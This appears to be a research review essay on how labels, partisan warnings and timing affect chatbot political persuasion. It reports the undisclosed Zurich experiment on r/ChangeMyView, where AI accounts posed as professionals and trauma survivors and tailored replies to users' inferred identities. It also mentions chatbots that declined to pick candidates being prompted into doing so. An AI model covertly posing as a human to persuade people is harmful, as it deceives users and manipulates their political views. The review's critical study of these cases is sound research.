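The chatbot raised support by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with the AI notice, but only 6.3 points with the added warning. The warning reduced the estimated effect on all 60 policies. People who saw the warning argued back more in their heads and found the chatbot more manipulative, but they were hardly any angrier and did not leave the conversation earlier.

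The AI notice was unlikely to have much effect, because 98% to 99% of people in every group realized they were talking to an AI. Almost a third of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The result is useful to regulators, since the European Union began to require such notices in August 2026. But we can learn little from it about how people would have responded if they had thought the speaker was human. The studies with false labels test that.

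The effect of the warning supports part of Lu and colleagues' account, because the warning changed what people believed about the chatbot's intent without changing its messages. But the warning also revealed that the chatbot would hide its purpose, so people may have been reacting to the dishonesty. The experiment also didn't include a human persuader, who might have lost just as much influence from the same disclosure. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that warnings before a conversation offer some protection. One of its experiments compared a general warning with one that also disclosed the chatbot's particular motives.

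A fair reader would also respond to the warning, since an argument from someone told to make it is weaker evidence than the same argument from an impartial source. Even so, people who knew the chatbot's side, method and instructions still moved by 6 points, half the effect without the warning, much as a juror can learn something from a lawyer paid to take one side. Perceived partisanship can separately reduce a chatbot's influence, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tests this directly.

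### The penalty for campaigns that use AI

People can be open to an AI's arguments and still object to a campaign that uses one. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them personally. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to contact people. The campaign would use either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and its aim was either to inform people or to persuade them. Participants only read this description and did not talk to a campaigner or a chatbot.

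The table gives the effect of each change on seven-point scales:

| Judgement | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
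| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

Using AI had statistically significant effects on every outcome except willingness to take part. People seem to dislike AI outreach and persuasion for different reasons. Persuasion mainly felt like a threat to their freedom, while AI mainly seemed unacceptable and made the organization look bad. In an unplanned analysis, AI also did more than persuasive intent to make people say that campaigns should not operate this way.

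Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that people would penalize the combination of AI and persuasion by more than the sum of the penalties for each. That did not happen in either country. In Britain, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum on four of the six measures.

This seems to contradict the finding that people prefer to hear opposing views from an AI, but the experiments presented the AI differently. Lu and colleagues presented ChatGPT as the author of a message and didn't mention anyone using it, whereas Jungherr and Rauchfleisch presented the chatbot as the tool of a campaign that disagreed with the participant. People are unlikely to see an AI as impartial when the other side is using it. The human in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment also had an advantage over the chatbot, because a campaigner may believe in the cause and can at least be held responsible for what they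 say.

In the United States, people with colder feelings towards those who disagreed with them showed a larger AI penalty on four measures, though the differences were small. This is the opposite of what we would expect if AI appealed to partisans because it spared them contact with opponents. In Britain, these feelings made no significant difference.

The penalty probably affects who talks to a political chatbot more than how much the chatbot persuades them. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew they were talking to a campaign's AI and still moved by about 13 points, but they had to stay for two rounds, whereas people outside a study can leave at any time. People were no less willing to take part when the campaigner was an AI, which suggests the penalty may keep few people away, but they also said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns in future.

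### Conceding to a machine

People arguing in public may refuse to concede because they would look foolish. According to the face-saving hypothesis, people lose no standing by conceding to a machine, so they should find it easier to change their minds in front of one. Ballot and colleagues draw on politeness theory, in which "face" includes a wish for approval and a wish for autonomy. A correction threatens both, and people may respond by attacking whoever made it.

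The idea has some support from outside politics. Ballot and colleagues cite research suggesting that people worry less about being judged by a computer, and that they will discuss stigmatized subjects such as mental health with a chatbot. But conceding an argument is different from admitting to a drinking problem, which risks shame whoever is listening. Conceding may hurt mainly because the other side has won.

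Most of the label experiments did not measure whether people were trying to save face. Boissin and colleagues mention that an AI might do better because people can lose face by admitting doubt to a human, but they recorded only beliefs and the text of the conversations. People who thought they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, with no significant difference in how they expressed certainty or built their arguments. Lu and colleagues measured perceived bias, knowledge and intent, and Goel and colleagues measured perceived objectivity and knowledge. Face-saving could explain an increase in belief change under the AI label, but these studies found no clear increase.

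Ballot and colleagues measured threat to face by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as that the responses had "undermined my sense of self-worth". People found the AI slightly *more* threatening to face than the supposed human, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They also found it more threatening to their freedom and less neutral. Threat to face had no clear relationship with how far beliefs changed, but perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about two thirds of the human label's advantage.

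This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The questions came from a scale for threats to social identity and asked whether the messages were hurtful, not whether conceding would have been embarrassing. People answered them after the argument, so those who had resisted the AI may have described it as threatening for that reason. Excluding people who doubted the human label could also have made the human seem more pleasant.

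Participants also had very little face to lose in any of these conversations. The supposed human was a stranger they would never meet, nobody else was watching, and participants gave their final ratings to the researchers in a survey. On r/ChangeMyView, people concede in front of an audience and under usernames that others may recognize. A proper test would vary the label and the audience, and record both what people concede to their partner and what they later say in private. If losing face is what matters, the AI label should help most in public and affect open concessions more than private beliefs.

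One result from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch fits the idea that AI makes political talk less socially risky. Among Britons, the more someone usually avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to take part with an AI compared with a human. The American result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. These people may fear losing face or simply dislike conflict. In the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, people who found the discussion toxic and disrespectful were more likely to stay silent, so a chatbot may be most useful to people who would otherwise never join the argument.

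## What happens when the AI is seen as belonging to a group

Most of the source labels in these experiments identified the speaker as an AI but didn't link it to a political side. In the United States, politicians and activists increasingly describe particular chatbots as tools of the other side. If people listen to an AI partly because they expect it to be neutral, these descriptions should make it less persuasive even when its arguments stay the same.

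### Warning people that the chatbot favours the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject:

- The federal government should cut spending in hard times, as a household must.
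- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for an American citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Participants chose between each belief and its opposite, then rated their agreement with the chosen statement from 0 to 4. For each person, the researchers picked a belief that the person had rated 2 or higher. GPT-4.1, which participants knew as ChatGPT, then argued for the economists' view over three rounds. It was told to be persuasive but not to invent evidence. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again, and anyone who had switched to the economists' statement scored 0.

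Just before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw a blank waiting screen. The others saw one of three messages. A general notice said that AI companies try to reduce bias but that no system is perfectly neutral. A light warning told Republicans that ChatGPT's training data leaned liberal, and Democrats that it leaned conservative.

The strong warning added details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw a photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticized their party, and saw a photograph of Altman with Trump. The photographs and the facts about Altman were genuine, so the same company could be presented as an ally of either party.

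| Message before the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Light warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Strong warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The strong warning reduced the chatbot's 1.20-point effect by 0.34 points, or 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The details about Altman added little to the light warning. The general notice that AI can be biased made no detectable difference. Such a reminder is apparently not enough, although this one also reassured people that companies were working on the problem.

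The true loss may be a little larger, because the researchers selected people who had just expressed at least moderate agreement, and some of them would probably have given a lower answer the second time without any conversation. If that accounts for 0.2 points of the drop in agreement in every group, the chatbot's own effect fell from 1.00 to 0.66, a loss of 34%.

Full reversals also became rarer. With no message, 34.4% of people ended up either rejecting the belief or not agreeing with it at all, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. Everyone who reversed fell by at least 2 points, because nobody started below 2. If the people kept from reversing stayed where they were, 12 fewer reversals per 100 people would reduce the average fall by about 0.25 points. That is most of the 0.34-point reduction, so the warning may have worked mainly by keeping some people from changing sides rather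 than by making everyone move a little less.

Still, the chatbot kept nearly three quarters of its effect on people who had just read that it favoured the party they oppose. The warning may matter more for future use, since people who saw the strong version were 0.2 standard deviations less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

### Why warned people argued back

DiGiuseppe and Robison examined the transcripts to find out how people resisted. They used a language model to compare pairs of conversations and pick the one in which the person was more argumentative, and in a separate run the one in which the person was more dismissive. Each transcript was compared about 30 times, and a statistical model turned the results into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

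People who saw the strong warning wrote and argued more. If they had simply discounted the chatbot, they would have written less or dismissed its points, but there was little sign of either. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best, because people defending their side look for counterarguments. But a fair-minded person who learns that a source is slanted also has good reason to question it, and someone less persuaded has more left to argue about.

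A better clue comes from participants whose belief went against their own party's usual position. For example, a Republican who supports rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left, then see it argue against rent control, which is unexpected from a left-wing source. A neutral source that is right 80% of the time would criticize rent control 80% of the time if the policy does harm and 20% of the time if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 4. A source that leans towards rent control might criticize it 60% of the time if it does harm and only 10% of the time if it doesn't, a ratio of 6. The warning should therefore make the argument more convincing to this Republican.

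Yet the warning reduced persuasion whether or not the belief matched the participant's party. This looks more like distrust of anything from the other side than a careful allowance for slant. But some participants may not have known where the parties stand on rent control, and others may have taken the warning to mean that ChatGPT was unreliable in general.

Identity-protective cognition would also predict that strong partisans react most to the warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less hostility towards the other party. Ordinary distrust would explain this, since a weak Democrat has as much reason as a strong one to be careful with a source that leans Republican.

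The sample may also have been too small to reveal a difference. The strong warning's effect on final beliefs was 0.22 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11. The margin doubles to about 0.22 when comparing the effect in two halves of the sample. Even if the warning had worked three times as well on one half as on the other (0.33 against 0.11), the difference would barely have been statistically significant.

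### Chatbots with an assigned party

In ordinary conversation, a person's party and opinions usually go together, so it's hard to tell which one others are reacting to. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by varying a chatbot's party and stance independently. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, described their position and discussed it with the chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

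Before the conversations, affective polarization averaged 47.5 degrees on feeling thermometers from 0 to 100. The table compares each group with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them:

| Chatbot | Difference in affective polarization | The same, among people who read its stance correctly | Share who read its stance correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, agreed | Baseline | Baseline | 97% |
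| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −3.1 | 54% |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −6.1 | 81% |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | −1.8 (not significant) | 63% |

The two unexpected chatbots reduced polarization in different ways. The out-partisan chatbot that agreed with people made them 4.3 points warmer towards the other party. The co-partisan chatbot that disagreed with them mainly made them cooler towards their own party, by 2.3 points, which not everyone would count as an improvement. Among Republicans, only the agreeing out-partisan chatbot had a significant effect.

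Kim and colleagues are cautious about the effect of the out-partisan chatbot that disagreed, because the effect disappeared when they excluded people who had misread the chatbot's stance. The chatbot had instructions to stay civil, so many people may have mistaken its polite disagreement for agreement. However, excluding people based on their answers after the conversation can make the groups less comparable.

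People who talked to a chatbot that played a member of the other party and agreed with them also came to think that the two parties were closer together on their issue, by 9.6 points out of 100. This is odd, because a chatbot playing a Republican who opposes tariffs is almost no evidence of how many Republicans oppose them. The shift happened even though participants rated chatbots with unexpected positions as poor representatives of their parties.

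None of the chatbots detectably changed people's own positions. The results support Kim and colleagues' conclusion that polarization can fall without persuasion. They are much weaker evidence that a party label stops a chatbot from persuading. Every chatbot had a party, so there was no unlabelled one for comparison, and nearly half of the people who talked to a disagreeing chatbot from their own party didn't notice that it mostly disagreed with them. Among those who did notice, positions became 1.8 points more moderate, which could have been chance.

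When 1,627 participants answered a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared. But people who had talked to a co-partisan who disagreed with them still saw the distance between their own position and their party's as 3.9 points larger. Participants had been most satisfied talking to the co-partisan who agreed with them, so a company that wanted to keep its users happy would have little reason to offer the others.

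### American and Chinese chatbots

A nation is also a group, so people might resist a foreign chatbot as they would one from the other party. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested this on 403 Americans in *The persuasive power of large language models*. About half read that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, a new American model, and the rest read that they would talk to ZhengheAI, a new Chinese one. Both were actually GPT-4o, which argued against each person's view for three rounds. The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

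Before the conversation, people trusted the Chinese model's good intentions and integrity less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but trusted its competence just as much. Views then moved an average of about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side, with no significant difference between the two labels. People conceded to both models about equally often, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages insulted the AI or its origin.

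Liu and colleagues calculated that the data were about 12 times as likely if the label made no difference as if it made one. For the surveillance topic alone, the figure was only about 3.5. The experiment was also much smaller than the one on party bias. A 28% loss of persuasion, as with the party warning, would have been about 3 points here, which is within the margin of error of roughly 3.5 points implied by the published statistics. So a national label could have reduced persuasion as much as the party warning did without Liu and colleagues detecting it.

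If the difference between party and nation is real, hostility may explain it. Liu and colleagues suggest that China seems distant to most Americans, while they see the other party in the news every day. China also had nothing obvious to gain from the topics. An American might be more suspicious of a Chinese chatbot that argued about Taiwan or trade.

The wording of the labels may matter even more. People in the party experiment read that ChatGPT's answers might be biased against their side, while people in the nationality experiment read a flattering product description that called the model a leading achievement of Chinese research and did not mention bias. A fair reader has reason to discount a source described as slanted, but not one described only as foreign. To compare the two kinds of group properly, researchers would need to warn people that ZhengheAI favours the Chinese government,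 or give a flattering description of a chatbot made by a Republican company.

### Bots that borrow a human identity

An AI can also hide what it is and pose as a member of the reader's group. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested a mild version of this on 4,955 Americans. They instructed GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a committed Democrat or Republican without naming the party. GPT-4 then wrote short messages for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that American elections are rigged.

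On average, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were no more persuasive than messages in the other party's voice or in no particular voice. The differences were all under 2 points out of 100, and none was significant. Only two individual issues were exceptions. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were more persuasive than those in the other party's voice by 4.3 points when they claimed that elections are rigged, and by 3.7 points when they opposed vaccine mandates.

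Readers correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so the experiment mostly tested a partisan style of writing. It can't show what would happen if people believed the author belonged to their own party. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe, or stereotyped them. They collected the data in late 2023, and newer models may imitate partisans better.

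Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a far less restrained test on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they operated 34 AI accounts there without telling anyone. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post, another model chose the one it rated most persuasive, and the account posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models had guessed from the user's earlier posts.

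The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The moderators later released the comments.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify all 1,532 of them:

| What the comment did | Share of comments |
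|---|---|
| Disagreed with or corrected the user | 93% |
| Cited laws, studies or other outside sources | 75% |
| Conceded a point or partly agreed | 73% |
| Drew on supposed personal experience | 65% |
| Referred to someone's social identity | 46% |
| Claimed a social identity for itself | 43% |

Two thirds of the comments did at least one of the last two things. Users later objected that accounts had posed as professionals and as people with personal trauma. Such claims can mislead even a fair reader, because a trauma counsellor's testimony about trauma patients deserves weight and the reader can't tell that the counsellor doesn't exist.

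By contrast, earlier studies cited by Jaidka and Ahmed found that most human counterarguments on the forum make no claim to authority, and that people agree and disagree about equally often. Those studies used other discussions, though, so different topics may explain some of the contrast.

The accounts earned deltas, with publicly reported totals of 6 to 12 per account. These totals don't show whether the false identities helped, because the archive doesn't record which version of the system wrote each comment, and accounts that claimed an identity in one comment often made concessions and cited studies as well. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to vary only the claimed identity, which they could do with volunteers who know that some of their partners will be fictitious.

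### AI companies as partisan symbols

Americans can come to see a chatbot as belonging to the other party without a researcher telling them so. DiGiuseppe and Robison describe attacks on AI from both the right and the left. Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an order in 2025 against "woke AI" in the federal government. Prominent Democrats have complained that AI reproduces racial and gender biases in its training data, and left-wing organizers have started a "QuitGPT" campaign to persuade people to cancel their subscriptions.

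During 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, became a partisan symbol, much as the strong warning made Altman one. In June, while the Trump administration was scrutinizing the company, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a partnership to use its AI in state government (Chakraborty, 2026, *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI*). By early September, a court had ruled that the administration's blacklisting of the company was illegal. The British progressive site Left Foot Forward covered the ruling under a headline that is itself a party cue, *Trump administration throws toys out of the pram* (Pickard-Whitehead, 2026). Later that month, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by Trump's allies to make the company's head, Dario Amodei, the face of AI "doomerism".

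Some suspicion of the models is reasonable, because they do differ. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reports that six chatbots handled political questions very differently and that some had clearer partisan slants. In October, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Local politics made only a limited difference. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

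OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and had demanded a recommendation, which is not how people normally use ChatGPT. The consumer apps refused to choose, but according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026), Tapan Parikh, who led the study, later got them to make largely similar recommendations with simple prompts. Still, a model's forced choice between candidates is a poor guide to how slanted its answers about rent control will be.

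The public has not yet split into a pro-AI party and an anti-AI party. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a September poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. In an October survey reported in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), Democrats had a small lead, with many people unsure or trusting neither party. In the same survey, 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably, and Republicans were warmer than average. These polls asked about AI in general, so they could easily miss strong feelings about particular companies.

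Political attacks could do more damage than the experimental warning, because people hear them repeatedly and from politicians they trust. They could also do less, because few people hear an attack seconds before asking a chatbot about an issue such as trade deficits. Republicans in the group that saw no message were already more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them, so some of the damage had probably happened before the experiment began.

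DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test what happens when people believe a chatbot favours their *own* party. This will matter more if people choose chatbots by reputation. A Republican who leaves ChatGPT for Grok may trust the new chatbot more and argue with it less, even when it is wrong.

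## Meeting the evidence through an AI before meeting the argument

In most experiments on AI persuasion, people give their opinion before the chatbot tries to change it. Even in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbot opened the conversation, it responded to a position the participant had already described. Outside experiments, people can ask a chatbot about a ballot measure they have just heard of, when they have no position to defend. If taking a side makes people read evidence less fairly, whether the conversation happens before or after they take one may matter as much as who or what they are talking to.

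### The first-contact hypothesis

The first-contact hypothesis is that people who learn the evidence on an issue from an AI before arguing about it will end up with different beliefs from people who first hear the same evidence in an argument. For example, one voter who has never thought about ranked voting might ask a chatbot how it has worked elsewhere and argue about it later, while another first hears the same facts from an opponent. The hopeful version of the hypothesis adds that the voter who asked the chatbot will give more weight to facts that hurt their own side.

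The voters differ both in where they got the evidence and in whether they had already taken a side when they saw it. If only the timing matters, reading a newspaper first would help as much as asking a chatbot first, but if only the source matters, asking the chatbot halfway through the argument would help just as much as asking it beforehand.

A fair reader might trust a chatbot more or less than an opponent, so if the source of the evidence affects what the reader believes, that is not necessarily a bias. An effect of timing is harder to justify, because under Bayes' rule the order in which the reader receives information does not change the final belief.

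The comparison is interesting only if the chatbot and the opponent present the same evidence. A chatbot will often describe both sides of a question, while an opponent will usually describe one, and that difference alone could lead people to different conclusions.

### What the experiments on order predict

Little and Nunnari found no order effect among people who only evaluated ballot propositions, but a clear one among people who had to argue about them. So timing should make little difference to a voter who asks a chatbot about a measure, reads the answer and votes, but it should matter for a voter who goes on to argue.

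That effect is probably small. Learning their side before seeing the evidence lowered final support by 3.4 points out of 100 among people who argued against a proposition, and raised it by 1.3 points among people who argued in favour. On average, people who knew their side first ended up about 2.4 points closer to it. Judging from the published margins of error, answers had a standard deviation of about 32 points, so the shift is about 0.07 standard deviations.

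Talking to an AI early might help because people who haven't taken a side have no reason yet to ignore facts that will later weaken their case. But they still have to remember those facts when the argument starts. Little and Nunnari's participants wrote their arguments within minutes of reading, whereas a voter might not argue about a chatbot's answer until weeks later.

The hypothesis also applies to fewer topics than it first seems to. Most politically active Americans took a side on gun control long ago, so a gun-rights supporter who asks a chatbot about the Faust study probably already has a side, even if no argument about the study has begun. The timing advantage is then mostly gone. Only the fact that the source is an AI could still help, and the experiments that changed the source label found little sign that an AI label makes people change their beliefs more. Meeting the evidence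 through an AI first is more likely to matter for an obscure ballot measure, a new technology or the first hours of a news story.

A chatbot's wrong answer could also be harder to correct if someone sees it before they start arguing. If the answer persuades them to take a side and they then start arguing, they may read later evidence less fairly, including any correction.

### Chatbots compared with search engines and voter guides

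No published experiment seems to have varied both the source of the evidence and whether people had already taken a side when they saw it. The closest experiments compare chatbots with other ways of looking things up. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* explains the worry behind them, which is that a search engine lists sources while a chatbot gives one fluent answer, which may be wrong.

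In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the institute's researchers tested this on 1,147 British adults, of whom 584 used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and 563 used a search engine. Each person researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics before and after, so the two they had not researched served as a control. Research made people believe true statements more and false ones less, by about the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

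Luettgau and colleagues conclude that chatbots work as well as search, but their data are not quite precise enough to show this. On the scale of their statistical model, research had an average effect of 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. They had decided in advance to treat differences of up to 0.05 in either direction as negligible. To show that the tools were equivalent, the whole margin of error should fall within that range, but it ran from −0.09 to 0.13. Search could therefore have been better by about a third of the average effect, or chatbots by half of it.

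Researching these topics also moved people towards progressive positions, and again the shift was about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine. So when someone's opinions move left after they ask a chatbot, the chatbot's slant isn't necessarily the reason.

In further trials with 1,711 people, bringing the total to 2,858, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen view. Neither instruction measurably changed how well people told true statements from false ones. This is only weak evidence that a persuasive chatbot is harmless, because a chatbot that argues for true statements in some conversations and false ones in others could change many minds without changing average accuracy.

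Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports similar results from two experiments with nationally representative American samples, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Those who used ChatGPT directly understood what they had researched somewhat better.

*The News with ChatGPT* reports less encouraging results from a comparison of GPT-4o's news search with Google News, using 592,008 articles that the two services returned for more than 80,000 political queries in eleven countries. GPT-4o's articles were less relevant and more controversial, though slightly less partisan. In an experiment with 921 people in the United States and India, those who used GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognizing misinformation, especially if they used it as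 a conversational chatbot.

The two sets of results may differ because the chatbots drew on different sources. Most of the chatbots that Luettgau and colleagues tested could not search the web and relied on their training, while GPT-4o's news search could pass on whatever it found that day. The search engine that Luettgau and colleagues used did not show AI summaries, but many search engines now display them above their results, so people who want to avoid chatbots may get an AI's answer anyway.

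None of these studies gave both groups the same material, but Ash, Galletta and Opocher came much closer in *BallotBot*. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each to one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control and sentences for theft and drug crimes. Half could read the state's official voter guide online, and the other half could question a chatbot that drew its answers only from that guide.

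The chatbot made no difference to how well people answered simple questions, which they could answer from the guide's opening lines. On questions that required reading further, people with the chatbot were 18% more accurate and about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. Given the chance, they also spent 80% longer looking into an aspect of the measure that mattered to them. A week later, without either tool, the two groups did equally well on a quiz. The chatbot had no clear effect on how people said they had voted, though that estimate was imprecise.

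This is a problem for the hopeful version of the hypothesis. A chatbot can help people find a fact they would have missed in a guide, but they can't use it in an argument a week later if they have forgotten it. People who used the chatbot more during that week scored higher on the quiz, but that may be because they were more interested.

Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a less controlled comparison that is closer to everyday life. Among 2,474 voters in California and Texas, some used an AI voter guide and others used whatever source of election information they preferred. The AI group reported less animosity towards the other party, and their policy views matched those of their chosen candidates more closely. The two groups could have read different things, so the result may come more from the nonpartisan data behind the guide than from the AI.

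The researchers wanted to know what happens when chatbots replace search engines and official guides, so none of these experiments compares a chatbot with a human opponent. Participants also didn't have to take a side and defend it afterwards. The results can show whether a chatbot is a reasonable place to learn about a subject, but not whether learning there first protects anyone from the effects of an argument.

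### An AI summary as the first account

People with no view on a subject may be the easiest to influence. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment for which the sociologist Daniel Karell and colleagues chose unfamiliar subjects for this reason. 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968 for better representation of ethnic minorities. Some read the Wikipedia entries and others read summaries by GPT-4o. They then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

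Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, a difference equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The summaries were accurate, and nobody had asked GPT-4o to take a side. When the researchers asked for a liberal slant, liberals, moderates and conservatives all became more liberal. A conservative slant mainly affected people who were already conservative.

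Karell suspects that summaries of a famous event, such as the attacks of September 11, would have had no effect, because people already hold firm views about it. The experiment did not include famous events, so this is untested. Such a result would fit the idea that first contact matters most when people haven't taken a side, but it would also fit Bayes' rule, since the same evidence moves an uncertain belief further than a firm one.

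The texts differed in emphasis and tone, so the result can't show whether it matters if an AI or a person gives the first account. A human historian who framed the strike as GPT-4o did might have moved readers just as far. Nobody argued with the readers afterwards, so we don't know whether the 2.5-point effect would have lasted if an opponent had given them a different account.

### How often a chatbot comes first

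In the survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs around the time of Britain's 2024 election. Yet when the researchers asked everyone which sources they had used to find out about politics, only 9% named chatbots. Some people may not think of a chatbot as a source of political news even after asking it a political question.

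Recent American surveys vary even more, mostly because their questions differ. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) and Shin's *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (2026) cover any use of chatbots for political information. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports how registered voters planned to learn about candidates. The Pew Research Center asked about news in one survey, described in Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026), and about the midterms in another, described in Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). In a third poll, the subject of Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, Pew asked people where they look first when news breaks.

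| Source | What people said they did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, April 2026 | Ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | About 44% |
| Shin, October 2025 | Got political information from a chatbot in the past week | About 20% |
| Haner, August 2026 | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| caucusai, May 2026 | Are likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
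| Van Green, October 2026 | Use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Mediaite | Turn to a chatbot first for breaking news | 1% |

The last figure comes closest to measuring first contact, and it is tiny. By comparison, 36% of people turn first to a news organization they prefer, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 5% to friends, family or acquaintances. But chatbot use is growing. The share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes was only 9% in 2025.

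People who do ask chatbots about politics have often heard something already. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 71% of the midterm survey respondents who used chatbots this way had checked the accuracy of something they had heard or read elsewhere. Some of those claims presumably came from an argument. The same people may also first learn about some topics from a chatbot, since 76% had looked up candidates' positions and respondents could give several purposes.

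Some people get political information from a chatbot without looking for it. In Shin's survey, only a third of those who had got political information from a chatbot in the past week said they had used one to find it. Search engines could expose many more people to political information from AI, because 62% of voters in the caucusai survey expected to use Google to learn about candidates, and Google shows AI summaries above some of its results.

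At least in October 2025, chatbots did not have a partisan audience. In Shin's survey, 19% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans had got political information from a chatbot in the past week, and only about one in ten in each party trusted chatbots. Over half of Democrats trusted traditional media, compared with about a quarter of Republicans. A chatbot might therefore be one of the few sources able to reach both sides before an argument, although neither side trusts it much.

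### A conversation without an audience

Conversation records suggest that people mostly bring chatbots political questions and tasks, not arguments. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Of the political messages, 64.7% were requests for information or an explanation, 13.0% for help with writing, and 11.8% for summarizing, translating or otherwise processing a document. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued.

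Zu defines politics broadly, including questions about benefits and immigration forms. In the largest of the three collections, only 4.8% of political conversations were about elections and voting. The collections aren't representative of users, because they come from people who agreed to have their conversations recorded, visitors to a site for comparing models, and people who published their chats. Zu also counts fact-checking as a request for information, so it's impossible to tell from the data whether someone is meeting a subject for the first time or wants to check an opponent's claim.

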